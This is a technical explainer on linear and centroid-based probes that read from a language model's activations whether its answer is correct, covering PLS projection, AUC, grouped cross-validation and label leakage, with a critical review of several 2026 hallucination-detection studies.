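# Simple classifiers on a reduced activation subspace for reading whether a language model's answer is correct

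## What the classifiers read and how their readings are scored

A language model can write a false answer as fluently as a true one. But the internal numbers it computes while processing a text differ, on average, between texts that end in a correct answer and texts that end in an incorrect one. A correctness classifier is a statistical rule that turns some of these numbers into a score, with a higher score meaning the answer is more likely to be correct. The simplest rules only measure distances to two average points, one for each class of text. Others also account for how the data spread around those points, or use several points for each class. Researchers want to know how simple the rule can be before it loses accuracy, and whether a more flexible rule is more accurate.

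### Activations and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it holds one list of numbers for each token position, called the activation at that layer and position. Each layer adds its output to the list it received, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. The smallest GPT-2 model, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation. Qwen2-7B, an Alibaba model with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per activation, so a question and answer totaling 20 tokens produce 28 × 20 = 560 activations.

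The classifiers described here mostly use just one activation vector, taken from a single layer at the last token. An activation in these models cannot depend on later tokens, so only the last position can reflect the whole question and the whole answer.

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Researchers run labelled examples through the model, store the activations and fit the probe to them, while the model itself stays fixed. The commonest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each of the d numbers in the activation by a weight and adds up the results:

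score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights w and the constant b. If the probe then separates new correct answers from new incorrect ones, the activations contain information that correlates with correctness. This doesn't show that the model uses the information when it writes. To test that, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes.

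### Class means and covariance matrices

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, so each example could be plotted as a point. Four correct answers are at (3, 1), (5, 3), (3, 3) and (5, 5). Averaging each coordinate gives their class mean, or centroid, which is (4, 3). Four incorrect answers are at (0, 0), (2, 2), (0, 2) and (2, 4), and their centroid is (1, 2).

The mean gives the location of a cloud of dots but not its shape. For the shape, statisticians use a covariance matrix, a square table with one row and one column per dimension. To compute it for the correct answers, subtract the mean from each dot, which leaves (−1, −2), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (1, 2). The average squared first coordinate is 1 and the average squared second coordinate is 2; these are the variances, and they go on the diagonal. The average product of the two coordinates is 1, and it goes in the two remaining cells:

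| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1 | 1 |
| Second coordinate | 1 | 2 |

So the cloud is taller than it is wide, and because the off-diagonal entry is positive, dots further to the right also tend to sit higher. An ellipse that leans to the right would be a fair sketch of it. In any number of dimensions the recipe is the same: with μ for the class mean, the covariance matrix Σ is the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ over the activations h in the class. (Software often divides by n − 1 instead of n, which makes little difference in a large sample.)

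The incorrect answers in this example have exactly the same covariance matrix as the correct ones. Their cloud is the correct cloud moved three units to the left and one unit down. This is a pure mean shift, so the vector between the means, δ = (4, 3) − (1, 2) = (3, 1), describes the whole difference between the classes. In a different example, the correct answers might form a tight disc and the incorrect ones a wide ring around it. Both means would then fall at the centre of the disc, so comparing distances to them would be useless, but a rule that accounts for the spread would separate the classes easily. Real activations could resemble either example or some mixture of the two, and the case for each classifier depends on which they resemble.

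More elaborate descriptions also need more data. A mean in d dimensions has d numbers, but a covariance matrix has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries. That is 36 entries in 8 dimensions and about 6.4 million in the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2-7B, which is too many to estimate well from a few thousand answers. This is one reason to project the activations onto a few directions first, usually with partial least squares (PLS), which uses the labels to choose directions along which activations and correctness vary together.

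### Two meanings of "correct"

In the paired-answer setting, also called teacher-forced, the researcher supplies the answers instead of having the model write them. For example, a researcher can feed the model the question "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" followed by "no", then the same question followed by "yes", and use a probe to tell the two activations apart. "Correct" here means that the supplied answer is true.

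Alternatively, in the own-answer setting, the researcher gives the model only the question, lets it answer, and uses the probe to predict whether that answer is right. Some probes read the activations after the answer is complete, and others read them before the model starts writing it.

The same dataset can serve both the paired and own-answer settings. TruthfulQA, the main dataset in this literature, collects questions that invite common misconceptions. *CHORD* (2026) describes each item as a question with a list of correct answers and a list of incorrect ones. These lists supply the labels for the paired setting, but the own-answer setting requires judging each generated answer. *CHORD* counts an answer as truthful if it agrees in meaning with an accepted answer and matches none of the known false ones. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (2026) uses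 a cruder rule on its test questions. The model generates one answer per question, and the answer counts as true if a program called BLEURT rates its similarity to a reference answer above 0.5. Either procedure will mislabel some answers, so a probe can be marked wrong when its reading is correct.

A probe that detected only question difficulty could still score well in the own-answer setting, where hard questions mostly yield incorrect answers. Detecting difficulty doesn't help in the paired setting, because every question contributes both a correct and an incorrect answer. The information that helps a probe therefore differs partly between the two settings, and a classifier fitted to supplied answers can do much worse on the model's own. Most of the evidence about simple classifiers concerns supplied answers.

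### AUC

Nearly all the results take the form of an AUC (area under the curve; some papers write AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct example scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Say a probe gives two correct answers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two incorrect answers 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pick one of each:

- 0.9 against 0.6: right order
- 0.9 against 0.2: right order
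- 0.4 against 0.6: wrong order
- 0.4 against 0.2: right order

Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. A tie would count as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC well below 0.5 means that the probe's scores contain signal but tend to rank the pairs in reverse.

AUC depends only on the ranking, so it requires no threshold between "correct" and "incorrect", but deploying a probe does. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe above would classify two of the four answers correctly, and with a threshold of 0.3 it would classify three. AUC also compares correct and incorrect answers across the whole test set, and most of these pairs come from different questions. A probe could rank the true answer above the false one within every question and still have an AUC below 1, because scores may run higher for some questions than for others.

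### Keeping the answers to one question together

A probe with thousands of weights can fit its training examples almost perfectly, so only its score on unseen examples is very informative. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the data into five parts, fit the probe on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. They report the average of the five scores, often with their standard deviation.

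Two answers to the same question share the question's text, and their activations tend to be similar. If a random split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, the test example is not independent of the training data. Grouped cross-validation avoids this by putting all answers to a question in the same fold.

Splitting related examples between the training and held-out sets can make measured accuracy too high or too low. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports a case where it was too low, using paired examples with opposite labels. After a random split of the individual rows, a probe at layer 8 classified only 24.4% of held-out rows correctly, well below the 50% expected by chance, because each held-out row was a near-copy of a training row with the opposite label. Accuracy rose to 56% when the split kept each pair together.

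Where the related examples often share a label, the score goes up instead. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compares splits on ScientistQA, a dataset with several questions about each person. On one subset, a small neural network reading a Llama model's activations had an AUC of 0.765 when all questions about a person stayed on the same side of the split and 0.904 when they did not. A second method, exact perturbation, rose only from 0.908 to 0.917. With a Mistral model, exact perturbation scored higher with grouping (0.824 to 0.681), but the neural network scored higher without it (0.867 to 0.846). A careless split can therefore favour one kind of classifier over another, which is a serious problem when the question is whether a more flexible rule is worth having.

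### The two main studies

Most of the direct evidence comes from two 2026 papers. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho et al., 2026) examines how many dimensions the correctness signal occupies and how simple a classifier can be. The first version covered nine models from five families; the latest covers eleven, from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-14B. The main dataset is TruthfulQA, with 817 questions. Cho and colleagues take the residual stream at the last token, reduce it with PLS, and score the probes by five-fold cross-validation grouped by question. All of their models below one billion parameters are base models, trained only to continue text, while all the larger ones were also trained to follow instructions. Any difference between the small and large models could therefore come from size or from training.

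Cho and colleagues choose the layer and the number of dimensions by the average AUC on the held-out folds. This tends to inflate the result slightly, because the best of many scores is partly due to chance. On two models, they checked the choice of dimension with a nested procedure that selects it using only the training data. The nested score was 0.005 lower for Qwen2-7B and 0.026 higher for GPT-2-Large, so this bias looks small.

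Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, use three base models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They test each model on 4,135 examples from TruthfulQA, 20,000 from HaluEval-Dialogue and 5,848 from FaithDial, for nine conditions in total. The last two datasets contain conversational replies labelled as factual or hallucinated. In a scaling check, they extend the work to 25 models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They too supply the answers and read the last token, but most of their classifiers use the full activation of about 4,000 numbers instead of a reduced subspace.

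The two papers also split their data differently. Lee and colleagues describe their five folds as stratified, meaning each fold has the same share of factual and hallucinated examples. Stratifying does not keep answers to the same question in the same fold, and if their TruthfulQA examples come from all 817 questions, there are about five per question. A higher AUC in one paper than in the other is therefore not evidence that its classifier is better.

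People or programs wrote the false answers in both studies' datasets, and the wording may also give those answers away. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) fitted a classifier to simple surface features of the text, without using any model's activations. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.973 on the question-answering part of HaluEval, where correct and hallucinated answers differ in word count. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the same features gave an AUC of only 0.525. Lee and colleagues tested for length and found an AUC of 0.546 on TruthfulQA, 0.610 on HaluEval-Dialogue and 0.511 on FaithDial, so length alone can't explain probes that score above 0.9. Other features of style might still contribute. *Judging by the Cover* also notes that the official TruthfulQA file has only 790 ready-made answer pairs, because 27 of the 817 questions lack a designated best incorrect answer. Anyone who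 pairs all 817 has to pick the missing ones from the longer lists of incorrect answers.

One experiment in *The Confidence Manifold* compares the main types of simple classifier on the same data. It uses the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-7B, TruthfulQA activations reduced to 8 PLS dimensions, n = 817, and five folds grouped by question. Cho and colleagues run six methods:

- logistic regression, a linear probe fitted directly to the labels, which serves as the baseline
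- distance to the two class means
- linear discriminant analysis, which adds one covariance matrix that both classes share
- quadratic discriminant analysis, which gives each class its own covariance matrix
- two prototypes per class, which a clustering algorithm called k-means places within each class
- three prototypes per class, placed in the same way

The model, the questions and the number of dimensions stay the same throughout, so a difference in AUC between two methods comes from the rule or from chance. Chance is a plausible explanation because, with 817 questions in five folds, each test score is based on only about 163 questions.

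## Finding the small subspace

In that comparison, every classifier receives only 8 numbers per answer. PLS uses the labels to produce these numbers, so part of the learning happens before the classifier gets its input.

### Partial least squares, step by step

Put the activations in a table X with one row per answer and one column per coordinate. Let y be the label, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. PLS then has five steps:

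1. Standardise the data: subtract each column's mean and divide by its standard deviation.
2. Find the unit vector w for which the projection Xw has the greatest covariance with y.
3. Compute the scores t = Xw, one number per answer.
4. Remove from each column of X the part that t explains. In symbols, replace X by X − tpᵀ, where p = Xᵀt / (tᵀt). This is called deflation.
5. Return to step 2 with what remains, until there are k directions.

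Step 2 has a closed-form solution. As Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, write it, w is proportional to Xᵀy. With a two-valued label this product is easy to work out. Suppose there are n₁ correct answers with standardised mean μ₁ and n₀ incorrect answers with standardised mean μ₀, n in all. Xᵀy adds up the rows of the correct answers, so it equals n₁μ₁. Standardised columns sum to zero, so n₁μ₁ + n₀μ₀ = 0, and therefore

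Xᵀy = n₁μ₁ = (n₁n₀ / n)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The first PLS direction is thus the difference between the class means of the standardised data, whatever the class sizes. The results in *The Confidence Manifold* agree with this. For nine models, Cho and colleagues report the AUC of the first PLS component and the AUC of a difference-of-means score in the full standardised activations. The two AUCs match to three decimals for every model, from 0.719 for GPT-2 to 0.910 for Llama-3.2-3B.

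Those results also show why step 1 matters. On raw activations, the difference-of-means score for GPT-2 falls to 0.469, slightly worse than chance, because a few coordinates with very large values dominate it. Step 1 makes little difference for Qwen2-7B, whose AUC is 0.833 on raw activations and 0.842 on standardised ones.

The eight two-dimensional points from the earlier example show what a second direction adds. Standardising changes the difference between the class means from (3, 1) to (1.66, 0.67), which gives w₁ = (0.93, 0.37). After deflation, the class means still differ by (0.22, −0.54), which gives w₂ = (0.37, −0.93).

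| Point | Label | First score | Second score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | correct | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| (5, 3) | correct | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| (3, 3) | correct | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| (5, 5) | correct | 1.9 | −0.4 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0) | incorrect | −1.9 | 0.4 | −1.5 |
| (2, 2) | incorrect | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| (0, 2) | incorrect | −1.4 | −0.7 | −2.1 |
| (2, 4) | incorrect | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.9 |

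The first score ranks 15 of the 16 correct-incorrect pairs properly. It misorders (3, 1) and (2, 4), but adding the second score fixes this, so the sum separates the classes completely.

These classes differ by a pure mean shift, and one number per point, the sum, is enough to tell them apart. PLS still needed two components because the two coordinates are correlated. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki state the general rule that, with C = XᵀX and δ the mean difference, the first k PLS directions span the same space as δ, Cδ, C²δ, …, Cᵏ⁻¹δ. Every later direction therefore comes from the same mean difference, multiplied by the covariance of the data. The number of components a good prediction needs depends on how the coordinates correlate and how those correlations line up with δ, so it is not a count of separate signals.

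Individual components have no fixed meaning, because rotating the axes inside the subspace changes every component without changing the predictions of an ordinary least-squares fit. Cho and colleagues therefore make no claim about what any single dimension represents.

### Projections that ignore the labels, and one that stops at a single direction

The usual alternative to PLS is principal component analysis (PCA), which computes the directions along which the activations vary most. A singular value decomposition (SVD) of the centred data gives the same directions. Neither uses the labels, y. PLS maximises the squared covariance between the scores and y, which equals the variance of the scores times the variance of y times the squared correlation between them, while PCA maximises only the variance of the scores.

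PCA can therefore miss a difference that is small compared with the other variation in the data. According to Lee and colleagues, the mean-shift direction accounts for less than 3% of the activations' total variance. The leading principal components may mostly reflect topic and wording.

Chemists, who use PLS to classify samples from many correlated measurements, faced this problem decades ago. *Discriminant analysis of high-dimensional data* (Kemsley, 1996) reported that PLS generally needed fewer dimensions than PCA to predict equally well. *Partial least squares for discrimination* (Barker and Rayens, 2003) formally explained why and concluded that PLS is preferable to PCA when the aim is to separate classes.

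Language-model activations show the same pattern. On TruthfulQA, averaged over three models, Lee and colleagues got an AUC of 0.926 with five PLS dimensions and 0.795 with five SVD dimensions. SVD reached 0.925 with 100 dimensions, so it retains the information but needs about twenty times as many dimensions to match PLS. Across all nine model-dataset combinations, the mean AUC was 0.910 for PLS with two dimensions, 0.941 for PLS with five, and 0.929 for SVD with 100. The folds were ungrouped, which may have raised all of these numbers, but both projections used the same folds.

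Linear discriminant analysis also projects the data, using the direction that maximises the squared distance between the projected class means relative to the variance within the classes. This direction is Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix and δ is the difference between the class means. Two classes have only one mean difference, so the method gives only one direction. In the eight-point example, it is proportional to (5, −2) and separates the classes perfectly without a second component.

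On real activations, the LDA direction does much worse. Cho and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.549 for it on GPT-2, against 0.719 for the first PLS direction. On Llama-3.2-3B the AUCs were 0.842 and 0.910, and they were nearly equal only on Qwen2-7B (0.840 and 0.842). The paper attributes this to the LDA criterion's sensitivity to differences between the covariances of the two classes. Estimation error is at least as plausible a cause. Computing the LDA direction requires inverting Σ, whereas the first PLS direction requires only the means. The sample covariance matrix has no inverse when there are more coordinates than training examples, as in the larger models here.

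In *Partial least squares discriminant analysis*, Brereton and Lloyd (2014) show that, for two classes of equal size, classification with one PLS component is equivalent to comparing distances to the class means, and using all the nonzero components gives LDA. Adding components therefore moves the classifier from the class-means rule towards LDA, so the number of components determines how much covariance to model as well as how many dimensions to keep.

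### How the AUC changes with the number of dimensions

Cho and colleagues varied the number of PLS dimensions from 1 to 32 on TruthfulQA and fitted a probe in each subspace. The table gives the AUC at one dimension, at the best number of dimensions, and at 32.

| Model | 1 dimension | Best (dimensions) | 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.758 (3) | 0.621 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.747 | 0.790 (3) | 0.676 |
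| GPT-2-Large | 0.750 | 0.791 (3) | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.847 | 0.895 (4) | 0.813 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.814 | 0.873 (8) | 0.810 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.817 | 0.861 (3) | 0.751 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.887 | 0.919 (5) | 0.881 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.828 | 0.896 (5) | 0.843 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.860 | 0.902 (5) | 0.849 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.895 | 0.931 (2) | 0.890 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 (2) | 0.939 |

All eleven models do best with 2 to 8 dimensions and worse with 32. The first dimension alone achieves 83% to 95% of the best subspace's improvement in AUC over the chance level of 0.5.

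The exact number of dimensions at which each model's AUC peaks matters little, because other small numbers give nearly the same score. Qwen2.5-14B has an AUC of 0.951 at 2, 3 and 4 dimensions. For Qwen2-7B, the scores at 3, 4, 5 and 8 dimensions differ by at most 0.006, while the standard deviation between folds is about 0.01. The choice of layer matters far more. In one model tested across layers and dimensions, the AUC at five dimensions rose from 0.52 at the first layer to 0.92 at layer 23. Changing the number of dimensions at layer 23 only varied the AUC between 0.86 and 0.92.

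A second sweep kept to Qwen2-7B at layer 20 and added three datasets: SciQ (science exam questions), FEVER (claims to verify) and CommonsenseQA.

| Dataset | n | 1 dimension | Best (dimensions) | 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 0.842 | 0.929 (12) | 0.892 |
| SciQ | 600 | 0.963 | 0.967 (3) | 0.942 |
| FEVER | 300 | 0.948 | 0.963 (5) | 0.948 |
| CommonsenseQA | 600 | 0.902 | 0.914 (2) | 0.851 |

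For the same model and questions, AUC peaked at 0.896 with 5 dimensions in one sweep and at 0.929 with 12 dimensions in the other. Cho and colleagues rightly point out that 12 dimensions are not distinguishable from 8 in the second sweep (0.929 against 0.924). They describe the second protocol as simpler, with one fixed layer instead of the best layer for each model. But the fixed layer, layer 20, is also the one they list as best for Qwen2-7B, so the choice of layer is unlikely to explain the gap. On FEVER, 32 dimensions did exactly as well as one.

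### Why extra dimensions hurt

Cho and colleagues treat the decline after the peak as the informative part of the sweep. They argue that if correctness were spread across many directions, adding dimensions would at worst make no difference. Since adding them makes the probe worse, the extra directions must contain variance unrelated to correctness.

This argument is weaker with limited data, because a direction can carry real signal and still hurt the classifier if the error in estimating it outweighs the signal. Their datasets have 640 to 1,280 labelled examples each, and most of the models have activations with more coordinates than that. Each coordinate of the measured difference between the class means has some sampling error. For standardised data and classes of equal size, these errors add about 4d/n to the squared length of the difference, where d is the number of coordinates and n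 the number of examples. Deflation removes much of the genuine difference but much less of the error, because the error is spread over all the coordinates. The later directions therefore increasingly reflect chance features of the training sample.

When the training set has fewer examples than the activation has dimensions, a linear boundary can trivially separate the classes, even with random labels, so fitting the training labels is no check on the classifier. For this reason, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) excluded two subjects with fewer than 4,000 abstracts when they classified scientific abstracts by subject from their activations in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*. Cho and colleagues saw a large gap between training and test performance in a paraphrasing test on Qwen2-7B. The AUC was 0.998 on the training answers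 and 0.926 on reworded answers to unseen questions, although some of the drop may come from the rewording.

If noise causes the decline, the peak should depend on the number of labels. The results of Lee and colleagues suggest that it does. Their three datasets are each at least three times as large, and going from two PLS dimensions to five still helped on all of them. A penalised logistic regression on the full activation did better still, at 0.952. With 200 labels or fewer, three PLS dimensions beat the full-width probe, but with 500 or more the full-width probe did better. A cleaner test would repeat the dimension sweep on one dataset while varying only the number of labels.

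Width and label count can't fully explain this, though. GPT-2 has the narrowest activations of the eleven models and loses the most between its peak and 32 dimensions (0.137), while the much wider Qwen2.5-14B loses 0.012. A strong signal probably withstands more noise than a weak one.

A sweep can also miss components that predict the label. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki test each component by removing the earlier ones, refitting the next direction on half of the data, and correlating its predictions with the outcomes in the other half, over many random splits. In their regression of emotional-valence ratings on word embeddings, the held-out fit barely improved after the second component, so a rule that prefers the smallest adequate model would stop at two. But the third and fourth components passed the test, with p-values of about 10⁻²⁴ and 10⁻¹¹. As the eight points showed, though, even a component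 that improves prediction may not represent a second kind of signal.

Deleting directions instead of adding them doesn't show how many dimensions correctness occupies either. Iterative nullspace projection fits a linear classifier, deletes its direction from the activations, and repeats. After 32 deletions, Cho and colleagues still measured an AUC of 0.75 for Qwen2-7B and 0.58 for GPT-2. If correctness occupied 8 dimensions and each deletion removed one of them cleanly, no signal would remain. But each fitted direction is partly noise, so a deletion may remove only part of the signal. Another method, RLACE, lowered the AUC for Qwen2-7B to 0.505 by deleting a single direction. In theory, as stated in the paper, one deletion is always enough to remove the linear signal for a two-valued label, however many dimensions the model uses.

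In the sweeps, a probe trained on several hundred to about a thousand labels usually does better with roughly 2 to 12 PLS dimensions than with 32, and most of its accuracy comes from the first dimension.

### Distributed alignment search

For the claim that the signal is causally low-dimensional, Cho and colleagues rely on distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns a subspace by swapping parts of activations. Take an activation a from a correct answer and b from an incorrect one, and let R be a matrix whose k columns are orthogonal unit vectors. The swap replaces the part of a that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part of b:

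a′ = a − RRᵀa + RRᵀb

Training adjusts R so that the prediction for a′ flips from correct to incorrect. The loss also includes an ordinary classification term and a small penalty that keeps R's columns close to orthogonal. Cho and colleagues trained on 64 pairs per batch for 50 passes through the data and repeated this for values of k from 1 to 32.

Cho and colleagues ran DAS on five models. The AUC peaked at one dimension for GPT-2-Large, at three for Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, and at five for GPT-2. The peaks are flatter than those of the PLS sweep. The AUC is at most 0.011 below its peak with one dimension, and 0.009 to 0.034 below it with 32. They conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect in these models.

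"Causal" here means only that swapping activations can flip the classifier's prediction. DAS was applied to stored activations, so the language model never continued its computation from a swapped activation. The procedure therefore doesn't show whether the model would have written a different answer, or how many dimensions would have to change for it to do so.

A low number of dimensions is also expected from the set-up. If the classifier is linear with weights w, its score depends on an activation h only through wᵀh, so replacing the component of activation a along w with that of activation b gives a the same score as b. One dimension is then enough to flip the prediction, regardless of how the model represents correctness. The results are also AUCs, not the share of swaps that succeeded, so a peak at three dimensions identifies the subspace in which correct and incorrect answers were easiest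 to separate, which is close to what the PLS sweep already measured.

One experiment in the paper does change the model's output. It consisted of adding multiples of the probe's weight vector to the layer 20 activations of Qwen2-7B while the model was writing. This moved the error rate on held-out TruthfulQA questions from 0.61 at one extreme to 0.52 at the other, while random directions had almost no effect. The result is better evidence that the direction affects the model's answers, but it concerns only one direction, and Cho and colleagues note that it can't bound the number of dimensions. Bounding that number would require performing the DAS swap inside the running model and checking its answers.

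### Keeping test labels out of the projection

Because PLS uses labels, it must be refitted on the training data for each cross-validation split. Fitting it on the whole dataset before splitting uses the test labels to choose the directions, even if the classifier is then trained only on the training data.

The damage can be large. Suppose the labels are coin flips, so that no honest probe can beat an AUC of 0.5 on average. Every example contributes to the mean of its own class. A mean difference computed from all the data therefore leans slightly towards each "correct" example and away from each "incorrect" one, including those in the test fold. If the d coordinates are independent and standardised, the AUC on the test examples comes out at roughly

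AUC ≈ Φ(√(2d/n))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With the 3,584 coordinates of Qwen2-7B and 1,280 examples, that is 0.99 for labels that mean nothing. Real activations have correlated coordinates, which behave like a smaller number of independent ones, so the inflation would be less extreme. PCA fitted to the whole dataset doesn't cause this particular problem, since it makes no use of the labels.

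Both main studies use only the training folds to find the subspace. Cho and colleagues fit the standardisation and the PLS projection on those folds, and Lee and colleagues estimate the mean difference within each one. Lee and colleagues also ran their probes on randomly assigned labels and obtained an AUC of 0.500 ± 0.003, the chance-level result expected if no test labels had leaked.

Deflation should also use only training data, because Lenartowicz and Plisiecki prove an error guarantee for their component test only when the earlier components are computed and removed using the training half alone. When everything is fitted inside the folds, a five-fold experiment produces five slightly different subspaces, so the reported AUC is an average over five projections as well as five classifiers.

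## Distance to the two class means

Once the activations have been projected, the simplest rule needs only an average for each class. It has three steps:

1. Average the training activations of the correct answers to get μ_c, and those of the incorrect answers to get μ_i.
2. For a new activation h, measure the straight-line (Euclidean) distance to each mean: d_c = ‖h − μ_c‖ and d_i = ‖h − μ_i‖.
3. Classify the answer as correct if d_c is smaller than d_i, and as incorrect otherwise.

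Statisticians call this a nearest-centroid classifier. In 8 dimensions it consists of 16 numbers, and fitting it takes two averages and no optimisation. Computing an AUC requires a score for each answer as well as a predicted class. Two obvious choices are the difference between the squared distances to the means and the difference between the plain distances. These always agree on the predicted class, but they can rank the answers differently.

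### Squared distances give a linear score

Expanding the squares gives

d_i² − d_c² = (‖h‖² − 2μ_i·h + ‖μ_i‖²) − (‖h‖² − 2μ_c·h + ‖μ_c‖²)

= 2(μ_c − μ_i)·h + ‖μ_i‖² − ‖μ_c‖²

The term ‖h‖² cancels, leaving a linear probe with weights 2δ, where δ = μ_c − μ_i is the difference between the means. If m is the midpoint between the means, the score is 2δ·(h − m). It is zero on the perpendicular bisector of the line segment joining the means. Moving an activation parallel to this bisector changes both squared distances by the same amount, so the score depends only on the activation's position along the line through the means.

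*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) builds a truth probe for medical questions by projecting activations onto δ and placing the threshold midway between the two projected means. This is equivalent to classifying by distance to the two class means.

In the eight-point example, δ = (3, 1) and m = (2.5, 2.5), so the score is 6x + 2y − 20. The correct points score 0, 16, 4 and 20, and the incorrect points score −20, −4, −16 and 0. Of the 16 pairs of one correct and one incorrect point, 15 are in the right order and one is a tie, between (3, 1) and (2, 4), so the AUC is 0.969. The rule ignores the tilt of the two clouds, so it does not completely separate the classes, whereas linear discriminant analysis does.

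When each question supplies one correct and one incorrect answer, δ is also the average of the differences within the pairs. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this pairing helps because whatever the two texts share cancels. For example, a question about arthritis adds medical content to both of its activations. The subtraction removes that content from δ but not from a new activation, which the rule has to score alone. If medical content has a component along δ, all answers to medical questions will score too high or too low. This lowers the AUC but doesn't affect comparisons between answers to the same question.

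### Unsquared distances change the ranking

*The Confidence Manifold* defines its score with plain distances:

conf(h) = exp(−d_c) / (exp(−d_c) + exp(−d_i)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d_i − d_c)))

The score is above 0.5 exactly when the correct mean is nearer, so the boundary is still the perpendicular bisector. To see what happens away from the boundary, factor the difference of squares:

d_i − d_c = (d_i² − d_c²) / (d_i + d_c)

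The numerator is the linear score from before. The denominator is the total distance to the two means, which varies between activations, so an activation far from both means gets a score closer to 0.5.

If the correct mean is at (1, 0) and the incorrect mean is at (−1, 0), the points (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 3) have the same projection onto the line between the means and the same difference of squared distances, 2. But their confidences differ when plain distances are used. The first point is 0.5 from the correct mean and 1.5 from the incorrect mean, which gives a confidence of 0.73. The second is 3.04 and 3.35 away, which gives 0.58. Points with equal confidence lie on a hyperbola with the two means as its foci, rather than on a straight line as they would with a linear score.

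This can reverse the order of two answers and so change the AUC. Suppose (0.5, 3) is a correct answer and (0.3, 0) an incorrect one. The linear score ranks the correct answer higher, since 0.5 is greater than 0.3. The unsquared score gives them confidences of 0.58 and 0.65, so it ranks the incorrect answer higher. If the labels were swapped, only the unsquared score would rank the pair correctly.

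Whether squared or unsquared distances rank answers better depends on the shape of the data. If both classes are round Gaussian clouds of the same size, the log-odds of being correct are proportional to the difference of squared distances. Distance from the line through the two means then carries no information about the label, and using it only adds noise. The unsquared score is the right one if the density of each class falls off as exp(−distance), which has heavier tails. A point far from that line is then almost equally plausible under either class, so its score should move towards 0.5.

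The published formula may not have produced all of the paper's AUCs. On full standardised activations, the rule's AUCs match those of the first PLS component, which is a linear score along δ. The unsquared distances in the published formula would very likely have given a different AUC for at least one of the nine models, so that experiment probably used a projection or squared distances. The results in 8 dimensions are labelled "centroid distance", which could describe either version.

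### Why the score is not a probability

The confidence lies between 0 and 1, but it isn't calibrated. If it were, about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 would be correct, for example. Nothing in the formula is fitted to make this true.

The confidence depends on the units of the coordinates. Doubling every coordinate in the two-mean example moves the point at (0.5, 0) to (1, 0) and raises its confidence from 0.73 to 0.88, although the answer is no more likely to be correct. The ranking of answers, and therefore the AUC, stays the same. The confidence is also capped, because d_i − d_c can't exceed the distance between the means. With means two units apart, the highest possible confidence is 0.88, even in a region where every answer is correct. The formula also doesn't include the base rate of correct answers, so a point midway between the means always gets 0.5, whether the model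 is right 50% or 90% of the time.

Platt scaling is a standard way to turn scores into probabilities by fitting a logistic curve with two parameters. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) applies it to support vector machines, another kind of classifier whose output isn't a probability. It would work the same way here, and it would leave the AUC unchanged because an increasing curve preserves the order of the scores. The probabilities would be reliable only for answers like those used to fit the curve. For example, a curve fitted to supplied answers, half of them correct, would need refitting for a model that answers 80% of questions correctly.

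### Measured results in 8 dimensions

*The Confidence Manifold* compares the centroid rule with a logistic-regression probe on nine models, using TruthfulQA and 8 PLS dimensions for both.

| Model | Linear probe | Centroid distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.757 | 0.766 | +0.009 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.787 | 0.799 | +0.012 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.777 | 0.797 | +0.020 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.881 | 0.885 | +0.004 |
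| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.859 | 0.859 | 0.000 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.846 | 0.851 | +0.005 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.922 | 0.919 | −0.003 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.885 | 0.891 | +0.006 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.890 | 0.897 | +0.007 |

The centroid rule beats the trained probe on seven models, ties on one and loses on one, with an average lead of 0.007. Most of the differences are well below the standard deviation between folds, which ranges from 0.012 to 0.045. These results support the claim that the centroid rule, which uses only the two class means, does about as well as a trained probe in this subspace, but they are weak evidence that it does better.

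The centroid rule comes within 0.02 of the linear probe, but the nearest-convex-hull rule, which measures the distance to the smallest convex region containing each class's training points, falls short of the probe by 0.022 to 0.051 on every model. A more detailed description of the classes can therefore make the classifier noticeably worse. The hull results also don't match the paper's statement that all its geometric classifiers come within 0.02 of the probe.

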